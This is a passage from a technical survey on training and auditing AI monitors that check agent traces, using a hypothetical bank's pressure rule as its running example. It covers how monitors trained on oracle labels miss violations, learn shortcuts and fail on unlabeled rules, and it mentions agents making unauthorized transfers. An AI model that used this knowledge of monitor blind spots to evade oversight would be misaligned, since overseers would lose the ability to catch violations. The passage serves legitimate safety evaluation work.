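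Quirky models have another advantage. Mallen and colleagues trained them on correct answers in Alice's prompts, so the models must contain the knowledge the probes look for in some form. The bank's base model has had no such training on pressure. Neither group tested a model that was being pushed to evade detection.

### Newer methods and harder tests

The training labels fit two interpretations, so Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to learn both. Their method, ACE, trains two classifiers that fit the same trusted labels, then picks out the unlabeled target cases on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there. A few true labels from the target are enough to choose between the classifiers. For the tampering data, no target labels are needed, because the wanted classifier is the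 one that predicts failure where the other predicts success.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on the diamonds and the stories without using any check results from the untrusted sets. On the diamonds, it came within one percentage point of probing for evidence of tampering, which remained the best method on both datasets. In their rerun, that probe scored 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories, up from 0.95 and 0.86 originally. They suspect that the scores changed because the prediction models were initialized and trained differently, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. The stories score rose ten points without a new method, which suggests that training details caused part of the original gap to the ceiling.

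ACE needs an estimate of how often the two interpretations disagree. Daniels and colleagues assumed at least 10%, which was about the true share of false successes, but the method did poorly in other experiments when the assumed minimum was too high. The two classifiers can also disagree about something irrelevant. At the bank, people could choose between two monitors by judging a few sales conversations on which the monitors disagree, but this achieves little if the monitors differ only in how they treat long conversations.

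In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most conspicuous feature in the data. They tested methods that use no labels, as well as a probe trained on easy labeled statements that one number is larger than another. Adding a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a math problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. Changing the punctuation or tense had much less effect.

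In another test, the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was factually correct. Almost all the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A monitor that receives the text of the pressure rule might likewise respond to something more noticeable than pressure, such as the customer's annoyance. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. That is a problem for borderline cases of pressure, where a useful monitor would be unsure.

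Canavan and colleagues did get one encouraging result with labels that a program could supply, when they applied the number-comparison probe to sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of the commands in the training set were safe. The probe reads the model's activations after a question and a proposed answer, so it can learn from number comparisons what a correct answer looks like and rely on the model's existing knowledge of which commands are malicious. This is close to what the bank wants. But with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the same probe scored only 0.67, and without labeled malicious commands nobody could have known which of the two models to trust.

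## Observation: classifiers trained on the output of tools

In constructed tests, researchers deliberately create a gap between the check's result and the truth. In several older fields, a similar gap arose unplanned because researchers needed more labels than people could supply and used a program to produce or select them. Other researchers later inspected the labels by hand or tried the classifiers on new data. Their findings concern real cases, but they rarely isolate one cause, and almost none involve a change of rule as large as the one from transfers to pressure.

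### How a model checker labels a program

Software bugs are the closest parallel, because one of the labeling tools, ESBMC, is a formal oracle. It is a bounded model checker, which searches the possible runs of a program, up to a certain length, for one in which something forbidden happens. Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2023), in *The FormAI Dataset*, used it to label 112,000 small C programs that GPT-3.5 had written. Their prompts combined 200 subjects with 100 styles to make the programs varied.

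ESBMC turns the program into a logical formula. A state s consists of the current position in the program and the values of all its variables. Let I(s) mean that the program can start in s, T(s, s′) that it can move from s to s′ in one step, and φ(s) that nothing forbidden happens in s. For runs of up to k states, the formula is

I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ)).

A solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they describe a counterexample, which is a run that ends in an error. If there are none, no run of that length contains an error of the kind φ describes.

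For example, in a separate test outside the dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote a short program that asks for two whole numbers and prints their sum. An ordinary C integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647 on most machines. The solver can find inputs that exceed this limit, such as that number and 1, whose sum wraps around to −2,147,483,648. ESBMC reports an arithmetic overflow and the line where it happens. When Tihanyi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a secure version, both models only added a check that the user had typed a number.

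The "vulnerable" labels are more reliable than the "not vulnerable" ones. A counterexample backs every "vulnerable" label, so these should be right unless ESBMC has a bug. Running it on the dataset exposed seven bugs, which its developers fixed. A "not vulnerable" label holds only up to the bound. To save time, Tihanyi and colleagues limited ESBMC to one pass through each loop and 30 seconds per program. Suppose a loop writes one number per pass into an array with room for five. The error occurs on the sixth pass, but ESBMC stops after the first and finds nothing wrong. The dataset labels such programs "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k", but a classifier with only two classes drops the qualification.

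The bound affected the verdicts considerably. In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) tried different settings on 1,000 programs. With one pass per loop and a limit of 100 seconds, 536 programs passed and 421 failed. With unlimited passes and 500 seconds, 416 passed and 519 failed. ESBMC reached no verdict on the rest in each case. The longer search reduced the number of passing programs by more than a fifth. The researchers then used it to label 310,531 programs from nine language models. ESBMC found errors in 62% of them and verified only 8% as free of the errors it looks for. It ran out of time on 27%, and the remainder caused technical failures.

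Even a completed search covers only certain kinds of error, such as writing outside an array, following an invalid pointer or dividing by zero. It does not cover SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program passes them on to its database. Whether the text is dangerous depends on how the database interprets it. Tihanyi and colleagues explain that a general mathematical model of a database or a web browser would be very hard to write. A program that ESBMC has verified can still be open to this attack.

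### SecureFalcon

In *SecureFalcon*, Ferrag, Battah and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the FormAI labels because model checking is slow. ESBMC took more than seven hours to check a short program with two nested loops of a million passes each. SecureFalcon, a network with 121 million parameters, classifies a typical program in less than a second.

On FormAI test programs, the classifier was right 94% of the time. It missed 483 of 15,533 vulnerable programs (3%) and flagged 740 of the 4,528 others (16%). Flagging every program would have been right 77% of the time, since most were vulnerable. A random forest, an older method that combines many simple decision trees, reached 91%. Surface features probably explain much of this accuracy. Overflows in scanf and fscanf, C's standard functions for reading input, make up about 45% of the errors in the dataset, and a classifier can spot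 many of them by the function's name without working out what the program does.

The test programs also seem to overlap heavily with the training programs. FormAI contains 57,389 vulnerable programs but has 197,800 entries for them, because it lists a program once for every error. After cleaning, Ferrag and colleagues had 55,374 vulnerable samples for training and 15,533 for testing, which is 13,518 more samples than there are vulnerable programs. If each sample is a whole program and the cleaning removed duplicates within each part, at least 87% of the vulnerable test programs were also in the training set.

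The test labels have the same weakness as the training labels, because both come from ESBMC with the short search. If SecureFalcon correctly flagged a program that goes wrong on the sixth pass, the test would count it as a false alarm. Similarly, a bank that graded its monitor with the same oracle that trained it would measure agreement with the oracle and could not detect the oracle's mistakes.

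Ferrag and colleagues knew that ESBMC cannot detect SQL injection or command injection, in which an attacker makes the program run commands on the computer. They did not rely on transfer from memory errors. Instead, they combined six public datasets that cover more kinds of bug, including command injection, and trained on those as well. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100 for some of the kinds in this second dataset:

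| Kind of bug | Can ESBMC detect it? | Test cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | No | 574 | 99 |
| Overflow of a buffer on the stack | Yes | 608 | 99 |
| Integer overflow | Yes | 662 | 87 |
| Use of a null pointer | Yes | 2,300 | 53 |
| Writing outside a buffer | Yes | 524 | 26 |

The score of 99 for command injection is not evidence of transfer, since the training data contained such bugs. It may not be good evidence of skill either, because one of the six datasets, Juliet, consists of artificial test cases built around known bug patterns, and near-perfect scores are easy to get on code like that. The table has no separate score for SQL injection. There is also no sign in the table that bugs are easier to learn when a formal tool can detect them. Writes outside a buffer are a standard target for ESBMC, but SecureFalcon did badly on them, perhaps because it had few examples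 and confused them with a broader category of memory error.

### Transfer to bugs the tool cannot find

Nobody appears to have trained a classifier on ESBMC's labels for memory errors and then tested it on injection bugs. Researchers have used labels from other sources, mainly records of security fixes, to test whether a classifier trained on one kind of bug can detect another, and the results are mixed.

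*An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) trained models on one of five kinds of bug and tested them on the other four. Most had a much lower F1 on the kinds they had not been trained on. LineVul, which is based on a pretrained transformer, was an exception. It detected errors in computed values better after training on other kinds of bug than after training on value errors. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) reports partial transfer between related weaknesses, notably between several forms of memory error. Both results fit the expansion theory, in which labels help with uncovered cases that are close to covered ones.

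*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with larger language models. The probes read the models' activations and were trained on four types of weakness. The test used pairs of real code from before and after a security fix, and the probe succeeded if it scored the vulnerable version higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

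| Model | Weakness types seen in training | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% |

All five probes did clearly better than chance on unseen types, and for three of the models performance dropped little or not at all. This is encouraging for the bank, because something about insecure code in general seems to carry over. The probes were still weak, since even the best one wrongly rated the repaired code as less secure in about three of ten unseen pairs.

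In *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on tasks related to either injection or memory errors wrote secure code more often on tasks from the other group. The experiment tested writing code, not detecting bugs, and the training data included a stronger model's reasoning for each task, which listed possible weaknesses and checked them one by one. Checking this way is useful for any kind of bug. An oracle's labels, "broken" or "kept", contain no such reasoning, so the bank cannot expect the same benefit from them alone.

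Injection is also a much easier target than pressure, because other tools can detect injection where one tool cannot, while no better tool exists for pressure. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 static analyzers, which examine code without running it. Together they can detect 161 kinds of weakness, and injection is among the most common targets. Many of them follow user input through the program to see whether it reaches a database query unchecked, though they raise more false alarms than a model checker.

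The base model may be weaker on these bugs as well. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that earlier tests underrated language models by leaving out the surrounding code. With that context, the best models reached an F1 of about 70 on bugs with simple, fixed patterns, such as reading outside a buffer or integer overflow. They did worse on faulty access control and on the category that includes injection, both of which depend more on what the application is for. If the same holds for agents, a base model will need the most help with the rules that an oracle cannot check.

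### New projects and better labels

Much of the research on learned bug detectors concerns a smaller jump, from one dataset to other code with the same kinds of bug. Even here, early results were poor. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) took four detectors with published accuracies of up to 95% and tested them on functions from real projects, including the browser Chromium and the operating system Debian. Performance fell by about 73% on average, and was still about 54% below the published results after they retrained the detectors on real code.

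For one detector, VulDeePecker, precision (the share of flags that are right) fell from 86.9% to 11.1%, and retraining raised it only to 17.7%. Some of this decline would have happened even if the detector had worked as well as before, because bugs are rarer in real code. About 10% of the functions from Chromium and Debian are vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would give a precision of about 10%, only slightly below the detector's 11.1%.

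Chakraborty and colleagues found several reasons. Up to 68% of the samples in the older datasets were duplicates, so many test cases also appeared in the training data. Some detectors had learned variable and function names that happened to occur with bugs in one dataset. Others treated code as a plain sequence of words and missed connections between distant lines, such as one that moves a pointer and a later one that frees the memory it should point to. The training examples were often artificial or labeled by static analyzers, and the detectors learned to repeat the analyzers' false alarms. Removing duplicates, balancing the data and using a model that represents the structure of the code improved the results considerably.

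These networks were small, so their failures are poor evidence about current language models, but later studies found the same problem. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with more accurate labels and a more realistic share of bugs. A model with 7 billion parameters scored an F1 of 68.3 on an older dataset, BigVul, but only 3.1 on PrimeVul. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reported that moving four detectors to realistic data lowered precision by up to 95 percentage points and F1 by up to 91.

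Classifiers have particular difficulty with new projects. In the 2022 comparison of bug detectors, F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.11 higher on average when training and test code came from the same projects, and the largest difference was 0.32. Training on functions from about 50 projects was no better than training on the same number of functions from Chromium alone, and for five of six models it was slightly worse. Baxter's theory should therefore not be read too simply, because a collection of projects can vary in ways that don't matter for the target.

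Better training data can help, though. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) found that models trained on existing datasets did poorly on an independent test of 25 dangerous kinds of weakness. A small model trained on a new dataset, TitanVul, had an accuracy of 0.788 on that test but 0.583 on held-out examples from TitanVul. Accuracy on data like the training data can overstate or understate accuracy on an independent test.

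*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) reports a more careful test with 8,065 pairs, each containing one function before and after a security fix. The two versions are almost identical, so a model can't tell them apart by project or coding style. All the bugs involve memory and similar resources. Some test pairs resembled the training pairs. Others involved a new pattern of fix, a project absent from training, or a vulnerability that became public later.

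On unfamiliar code, accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points, toward the 50% expected from guessing. It fell most on code from new projects. Code from a later period was further from the training data in the model's internal representation, but accuracy fell less on it, so such distances are an imperfect predictor of errors.

Ievtushenko and colleagues ranked the repaired functions by how closely they resembled vulnerable functions from the training data. The model wrongly flagged 9.4% of the least similar tenth and 58.8% of the most similar tenth. It was apparently reacting to code that looks like a place where bugs occur and missing the small change that removes the bug. A monitor trained on transfers could fail the same way, by flagging conversations that look like violations even when the agent followed the rule.

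A bug detector reads source code and has to infer what the program would do, whereas a monitor reads a record of what the agent did. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 judged security correctly 61% of the time from source code and 88% of the time from a record of the program under attack. Monitors may therefore do better than the poor results of bug detectors suggest, at least for rules that an agent breaks through visible actions.

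### Chest X-rays labeled from reports

Hospitals store millions of X-rays with the radiologists' reports on them. In 2017, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. A program had produced the labels from the reports alone, by searching for the names of the findings and using rules to catch negations such as "no evidence of pneumonia". The NIH estimated in the release notes that more than 90% of the labels were accurate.

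That estimate concerned how well the program had read the reports. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner instead checked the labels against the images, reviewing about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and a second dataset of arm X-rays. In ChestX-ray14, labels marking a finding as present were correct less often than the documentation claimed, by 10 to 30 percentage points for most findings.

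Some of the errors came from the text rules. For example, "emphysema" can mean a lung disease or air trapped under the skin, and the program gave both the same label. But a program that understood every report perfectly would still have produced many wrong labels. Radiologists write to answer a question from a doctor who already knows the patient. They may leave out what they both know, or name a diagnosis that rests on blood tests as much as on the image. The classifier is supposed to learn what the image shows, but its labels record what the report mentions. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit et al., 2021) found that radiologists who labeled the reports disagreed significantly with radiologists who labeled the corresponding images.

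Another problem remained even when the label was right. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung in the dataset had already received treatment, and their X-rays showed the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. A classifier can find these patients by looking for the tube. In a follow-up study, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and three colleagues found that the classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without. A hospital would want the classifier mainly for patients without a tube, because nobody has noticed their condition yet.

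The bank could create the same situation when it provokes violations for its training data. If its testers write most of the unauthorized transfers in a hurry, with invented names and round sums, the monitor may learn to recognize the testers' work. Every label would be correct, and the monitor would do well on held-out traces from the same collection but worse on the violations that real agents commit.

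### Abusive messages found by keyword

Abuse is rare on social media, so a random sample of messages contains little of it. To get enough examples, researchers have used a program to search for words and topics that attract abuse, then asked people to label the results. The program determines which messages get labeled, but not which labels they get.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer examined the consequences in *Detection of Abusive Language* (2019). In one widely used set of Twitter messages, the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator" and "football", neither of which is abusive. The search had found many sexist remarks about women who comment on sports but few harmless messages about sports, so a classifier could score well by treating the word "football" as a sign of abuse.

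Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist messages, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. Messages from the same accounts appeared in both the training and test data, so a classifier could also score well by recognizing a person's writing style instead of racism. Scores on popular datasets fell considerably when Wiegand and colleagues tested classifiers under conditions that reduced these biases. The effect was largest on datasets with much implicit abuse. Such abuse contains no insulting words for a classifier to learn from, so the easiest patterns to find are topic and author.

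Pressure on a bank customer is mostly implicit in this sense. Suppose the bank searches its conversations for phrases such as "last chance" and pays people to judge the results. If agents use that phrase mainly when they sell travel insurance in the summer, the monitor could learn to flag travel insurance, even if the labels are excellent. The monitor would also be trained on hardly any examples of agents who apply pressure politely.

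### When only some cases have a label

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this kind of problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their main example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only if the defendant is released does the court learn whether they would come back. Someone who trains a program to predict which defendants will return therefore has outcomes only for those who were released.

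Released defendants also differ from jailed ones in ways the data do not record. The judge may have noticed that a defendant seemed confused or had family in the courtroom. Two defendants with identical files can therefore pose different risks, and the one in jail is probably riskier. Matching labeled and unlabeled cases on everything in the file does not remove this difference.

A similar thing can happen at the bank. Suppose it has 1,000 sales conversations and asks reviewers to judge only the 100 that led to a complaint. The reviewers find pressure in 50 of these. The bank does not know that there was also pressure in 60 of the other 900, where the customer did not notice it or did not bother to complain.

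| | Complaint, so labeled | No complaint, so unlabeled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Conversations with pressure | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Violations the monitor catches | 45 | 6 | 51 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 90% | 54% |

If the monitor also raises five false alarms among the labeled conversations, its accuracy there is 90%. The bank sees a miss rate of 10%, while the true one is 54%. This gap could arise because customers complain about blunt pressure, and a monitor trained on their complaints learns to recognize blunt pressure. Without further information, the labeled conversations don't narrow down the overall accuracy much either. The monitor is right on 90 of them and could be right on anywhere from none to all of the other 900, so its overall accuracy is between 9% and 99%.

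Formal tools can also leave cases unlabeled selectively. In the larger FormAI collection, ESBMC ran out of time on 16% of the programs by Gemma-7B and 37% of those by GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the longest programs on average. Length doesn't explain all the differences between models, but if a classifier were trained only on programs with a verdict, its training data would include too few that are hard to analyze.

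Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If a judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, the outcomes of those 90 are known. To estimate how a program would do if it released only 80, researchers have it choose the ten riskiest of the 90 to detain, then count how many of the remaining 80 failed to return. They can compare that count with the count for a stricter judge who released 80 of 100 defendants. This works if the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that both judges see similar defendants.

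Contraction needs at least one source that labels a large share of the relevant cases. The bank could meet this requirement for complaints if one of its branches reviewed nearly every conversation. Formal oracles can't meet it for the pressure rule because they label none of the cases under that rule.

### Three different faults

The examples from software, medicine and social media involve three faults that are easy to confuse, because each produces a classifier that scores well on tests but performs badly in use.

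| Fault | Examples | Does a perfect formal oracle remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | ESBMC passes a program that fails on the sixth pass; a text rule confuses two meanings of "emphysema" | Yes |
| Unrepresentative labeled cases | Most patients with a collapsed lung have a tube; most abusive messages come from a few accounts | No |
| Labels for a different question | A report mentions pneumonia, but the question is what the image shows; a program has no memory errors, but the question is whether it is secure | No |

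A perfect oracle never gives a wrong verdict on the written formula and the recorded facts. For software, at least, it cannot also give a verdict every time because, as Ferrag and colleagues point out, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it contains an error. The cases it leaves without a verdict make the labeled cases less representative. Raising ESBMC's limits removed wrong labels from the FormAI data but still left more than a quarter of the larger collection without a verdict.

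This trade-off is milder for rules about agents. A trace is finite and the authorization rule is easy to evaluate, so a script can label every trace correctly. But the traces the bank collects or provokes may not represent the ones its monitor will be used on, and neither more labels of the same kind nor a better oracle would help with that.

Labels that answer a different question are the hardest problem to notice, because there may be nothing wrong with the labels or the cases. This can happen when a formula does not match the rule it is meant to express, as with the authorization formula that counts one approval as permission for every later transfer. It can also happen when people know the question is different but hope the answer will be similar. Hermann and colleagues found that the weaknesses static analyzers detect are rarely exploitable, so a classifier trained on those warnings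 learns to find questionable code, which overlaps only partly with exploitable code.

The bank's procedure has this fault by design. Even if the monitor reads the text of the pressure rule, every label it learned from concerns something other than pressure. None of the fields above closed such a gap by improving the tool. Oakden-Rayner had to look at the images, and somebody has to read the conversations to judge whether they contain pressure.

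## Failure patterns and how to test for them

Reading conversations is slow, so a bank would want to learn as much as it can about a monitor before paying people to judge pressure. The earlier experiments show six ways a monitor trained on oracle labels can fail. Each has a recognizable sign, and most of the tests need few or no human labels.

| Failure | Sign in the data | Test that exposes it | Evidence |
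|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the oracle's trigger words or format | Good on cases the oracle covers, near chance elsewhere | Rewrite cases without the triggers, keeping the verdict | The word-counting classifier of Lang and colleagues learned two words and scored 50.1% overall |
| Excessive strictness | Harmless slips get high suspicion scores | Add typos or rounding to harmless cases | FoVer's trained model marked down a step for harmless rounding |
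| Worse than the base model on other violations | Misses fall under the training rules and rise under others | Hold out whole rules and compare with the base model | In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, training on insecure code raised misses on gaming in code from 0.49 to 0.86 |
| Fewer misses bought with false alarms | One error rate falls, the other rises, and AUROC barely moves | Compare AUROC, or miss rates at equal false alarm rates | The sycophancy-trained monitor in *AutoMonitor-Bench* had false alarm rates of 0.64 to 0.93 |
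| Learning what the checker would say | The monitor repeats the oracle's mistakes | Use cases where the check passes and the rule is known to be broken | Chakraborty and colleagues' bug detectors repeated the false alarms of the tools that labeled their data |
| Confidence in regions that were never labeled | Confidence stays level while accuracy falls | Sort cases by distance from the training data | A code model tested by Ievtushenko and colleagues lost 14 points of accuracy and almost no confidence |

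Changing only a monitor's prompt can reduce misses but increase false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for each violation, miss rates on safety and permission violations fell, but false alarm rates rose sharply. A monitor can easily find suspicious-looking text to quote even when there is no violation.

### Hold out whole rules

Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of the data they collected, which can be misleading. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that read a language model's activations to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on random held-out prompts but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

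The classifiers had partly learned to recognize the datasets. Eleven datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the source was enough to give the right answer. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap. A monitor could similarly learn to recognize the work of a bank's testers.

For a bank with thirty checkable rules, the test runs as follows.

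1. Group the rules into families. All transfer limits belong together, because a monitor trained on a $10,000 limit should find a $5,000 limit easy.
2. Remove one family from training, including its labels and every trace that testers wrote to provoke its violations.
3. Train on the remaining families, then give the monitor the text of the removed rules and new traces.
4. Let the oracle score the monitor and the untrained base model, using the same prompt for both. Record AUROC as well as the two error rates at a threshold chosen on the training rules.
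5. Repeat this for every family and look at the worst results, since a good average can include a family on which training did harm.

Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues ran such a test on essay scoring in *When Rubrics Change* (2026). Human graders had scored 500 student essays from 0 to 4 under six rubrics for critical thinking. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on some of the rubrics and tested it on the others, using essays it had not seen. They averaged F1 over the possible scores, so a model that rarely gives some of those scores does badly.

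| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.372 | 0.222 |
| Llama, trained on other rubrics | 0.399 | 0.353 |
| The same, with the test essays also in training, scored under the other rubrics | 0.470 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5, untrained | 0.532 | 0.450 |

Training on other rubrics raised F1 by 13 points but accuracy by less than three, so part of the gain may come from assigning the five scores in better proportions. In the third row, training on the test essays helped a good deal, even though their labels were for other rubrics. This result is more relevant to a bank, which could run its oracle on the same sales conversations it wants to check for pressure and get labels under the checkable rules automatically. However, all six rubrics require judgement, so the experiment does not test transfer from checkable to uncheckable rules.

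Fomin also describes a way to find which cues a classifier depends on. It compares a feature's weight in the classifier trained on all the datasets with its lowest weight when any one dataset is left out. A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 keeps only a tenth of its influence and is probably a shortcut. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features failed this check. The method works for simple classifiers with one weight per feature, so a bank could apply it to a probe but not directly to a fine-tuned language model.

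### Hide an oracle that exists

Developers who hold out a checkable rule from training can still look at the monitor's scores on it, adjust the training and try again. They could not do this with the pressure rule, because no program can check it. A stricter test is to treat one checkable rule as uncheckable until the training is final, and only then score the monitor on it.

The rule against repeating an offer after the customer has clicked "decline" twice is a good candidate, because it resembles the pressure rule. The bank would delete the clicks from the traces, so the monitor has to recognize a refusal from what the customer writes, but the oracle would keep the click log. The developers then make every decision, including the choice of base model, prompt, learning rate and threshold, without the oracle's labels for this rule. They run the oracle only after the monitor is finished, and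 compare its labels with the verdicts of the monitor and the base model. They can also train a copy of the monitor on the hidden labels to see how much better it could have done.

Canavan and colleagues worked in roughly this way. They withheld the known answers to the hard tasks from their methods during training, and trained separate models on those answers as a ceiling. Some information still leaked. For the methods that use no labels, they decided which end of the scale meant "true" by picking the one with the higher AUROC, which requires labels. They also used results on ordinary mathematics problems to choose which layer of the model to read. A bank could not make the first choice that way for a rule without labels, so it should list all such decisions before the test and check how it would make each one for pressure.

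Only the first result counts, because developers who see a poor score, change the training and run the oracle again are tuning the monitor to the hidden rule.

### Rewrite the cases

To test whether a monitor relies on trigger words, the bank first lists the words and layout features that best predict the oracle's labels. It then has a language model paraphrase the conversations with those words blocked, which is how Lang and colleagues produced film reviews without "incredible" and "horrible". The transaction log stays the same, so the oracle's verdict does too, and the monitor's verdict should not change either. The share of cases in which it does change shows how much the monitor relied on the wording. A low share doesn't prove that the monitor is good, because a monitor that passes everything would have a share of zero.

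Other rewrites should reverse the verdict while changing almost nothing else, such as by moving the supervisor's approval to just after the transfer. A pair counts as correct only if the monitor judges both versions correctly, which happens 25% of the time by guessing. Ievtushenko and colleagues scored pairs of vulnerable and repaired code this way. Their CodeBERT classifier got 39.5% of pairs right on familiar kinds of code and between 18.9% and 22.5% on unfamiliar kinds. On code from new projects, it still judged 51.7% of single functions correctly. A model that tends to give both versions the same verdict can be right half the time on single cases and still do worse than guessing on pairs, so single-case accuracy would have understated the problem.

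This test also works for pressure, but it takes some human effort. A reviewer can edit a pushy conversation so that the agent accepts the first refusal. An hour of editing might produce ten or twenty pairs that test the target rule itself.

### Measure the distance from the training data

To measure distance, a developer converts each trace into a list of numbers with a pretrained model and finds the most similar training example. The distance is one minus the similarity between the two. Ievtushenko and colleagues got the best results from an early layer of CodeBERT before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for the classification task had removed some of the information that distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar code.

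When the test functions were sorted by distance into ten equal groups, the fine-tuned CodeBERT was right on 83.4% of the nearest group and 47.9% of the farthest. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9%, but its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78, so anyone relying on that confidence would have had almost no warning of the drop in accuracy.

Distance is much better at describing groups than at finding single errors. When used to predict which verdicts were wrong, it had an AUROC of 0.593 for CodeBERT and 0.556 for Qwen. For the pressure rule, it might not even separate groups. If the monitor was trained on transfers, nearly every sales conversation will be far from the training data, so measuring distance will show only that the material is unfamiliar.

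### Why success on checkable rules can mislead

Even if the monitor passes all of these tests and beats the base model on every held-out family of rules, there are several reasons to expect worse results on pressure.

The text of a checkable rule tells the monitor nearly everything it needs. Someone who had never heard of banking could apply "no transaction above $10,000 without human authorization", but "do not pressure the customer" works only if the monitor already has the right concept of pressure. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes an extreme example. It defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions only asked which poem was better. A method that relies on a model's own concepts instead of human labels did no better than guessing. A bank's definition of pressure is less arbitrary, but it may include things a general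 model would not count as pressure, such as mentioning a customer's late payments during a sales call.

Checkable rules also have clear boundaries, at least on the recorded facts. Their test sets contain no conversations on which two careful reviewers would disagree, while a test set for pressure would contain many. And because a script produces the labels for every checkable rule, a monitor could learn habits that work for anything a script can check, such as looking for a missing entry, and use them to pass every held-out test.

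The number of rules also limits the conclusion. If a monitor succeeds on all thirty held-out rules, the true failure rate among such rules could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, even if we generously treat the rules as independent random draws. As in Baxter's theory, more traces per rule would not lower this bound, and the bound applies only to checkable rules.

Poor results are easier to interpret. If a monitor does worse than its base model on held-out checkable rules, it has failed an easier version of the task, and the bank has little reason to expect it to do better on pressure.

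### What a human audit costs

Only human judgement can establish the miss rate for pressure. Suppose the bank wants 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 5% of violations. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the monitor would catch *n* violations in a row with probability

0.95ⁿ.

This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, where it is 4.8%. So the bank needs 59 violations, confirmed by reviewers, and the monitor must have caught them all. If it misses any, the bank needs a larger sample, whose size it should fix in advance:

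| Misses allowed | Confirmed violations needed | Traces to read at one violation per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59,000 |
| 1 | 93 | 93,000 |
| 2 | 124 | 124,000 |

The number of violations is manageable, but finding them is not. At three minutes per conversation, reading 59,000 takes almost 3,000 hours.

Reading only the conversations that the monitor flagged takes much less work and shows what share of flags are right, but it cannot reveal misses. Reading only the conversations it passed doesn't reduce the work. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a violation and the monitor misses 5% of violations, it misses one per 20,000 conversations. Ruling out a miss rate that high requires reading about 60,000 conversations and finding no missed violations.

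The bank could search for violations with a second tool, such as a different language model. If 100,000 conversations contain 100 violations, the tool might find 90 of them by selecting 2,000 conversations, which reviewers could read. But even if the monitor caught all 90, it might have missed the other ten, which would make its miss rate 10%. Violations that are hard for one model to detect are likely to be hard for another. Also sampling some of the unselected conversations, with known probabilities, would remove the bias in the estimated miss rate, but reviewers would have to do much of the reading that the tool was meant to avoid.

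Staff could also write 59 pushy conversations in a few days. A monitor that catches them all has a low miss rate on staff-written conversations, but these may be blunter than what real agents produce. The test is still worth running first, because a monitor that fails it does not need an expensive audit.

### Let a model label events and a program apply the rule

A bank can reduce how much a monitor has to generalize, instead of testing how far it generalizes. Many rules combine a judgement with some logic, and only the judgement needs a learned model. Alamdari and colleagues' auditing method, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), separates the two this way.

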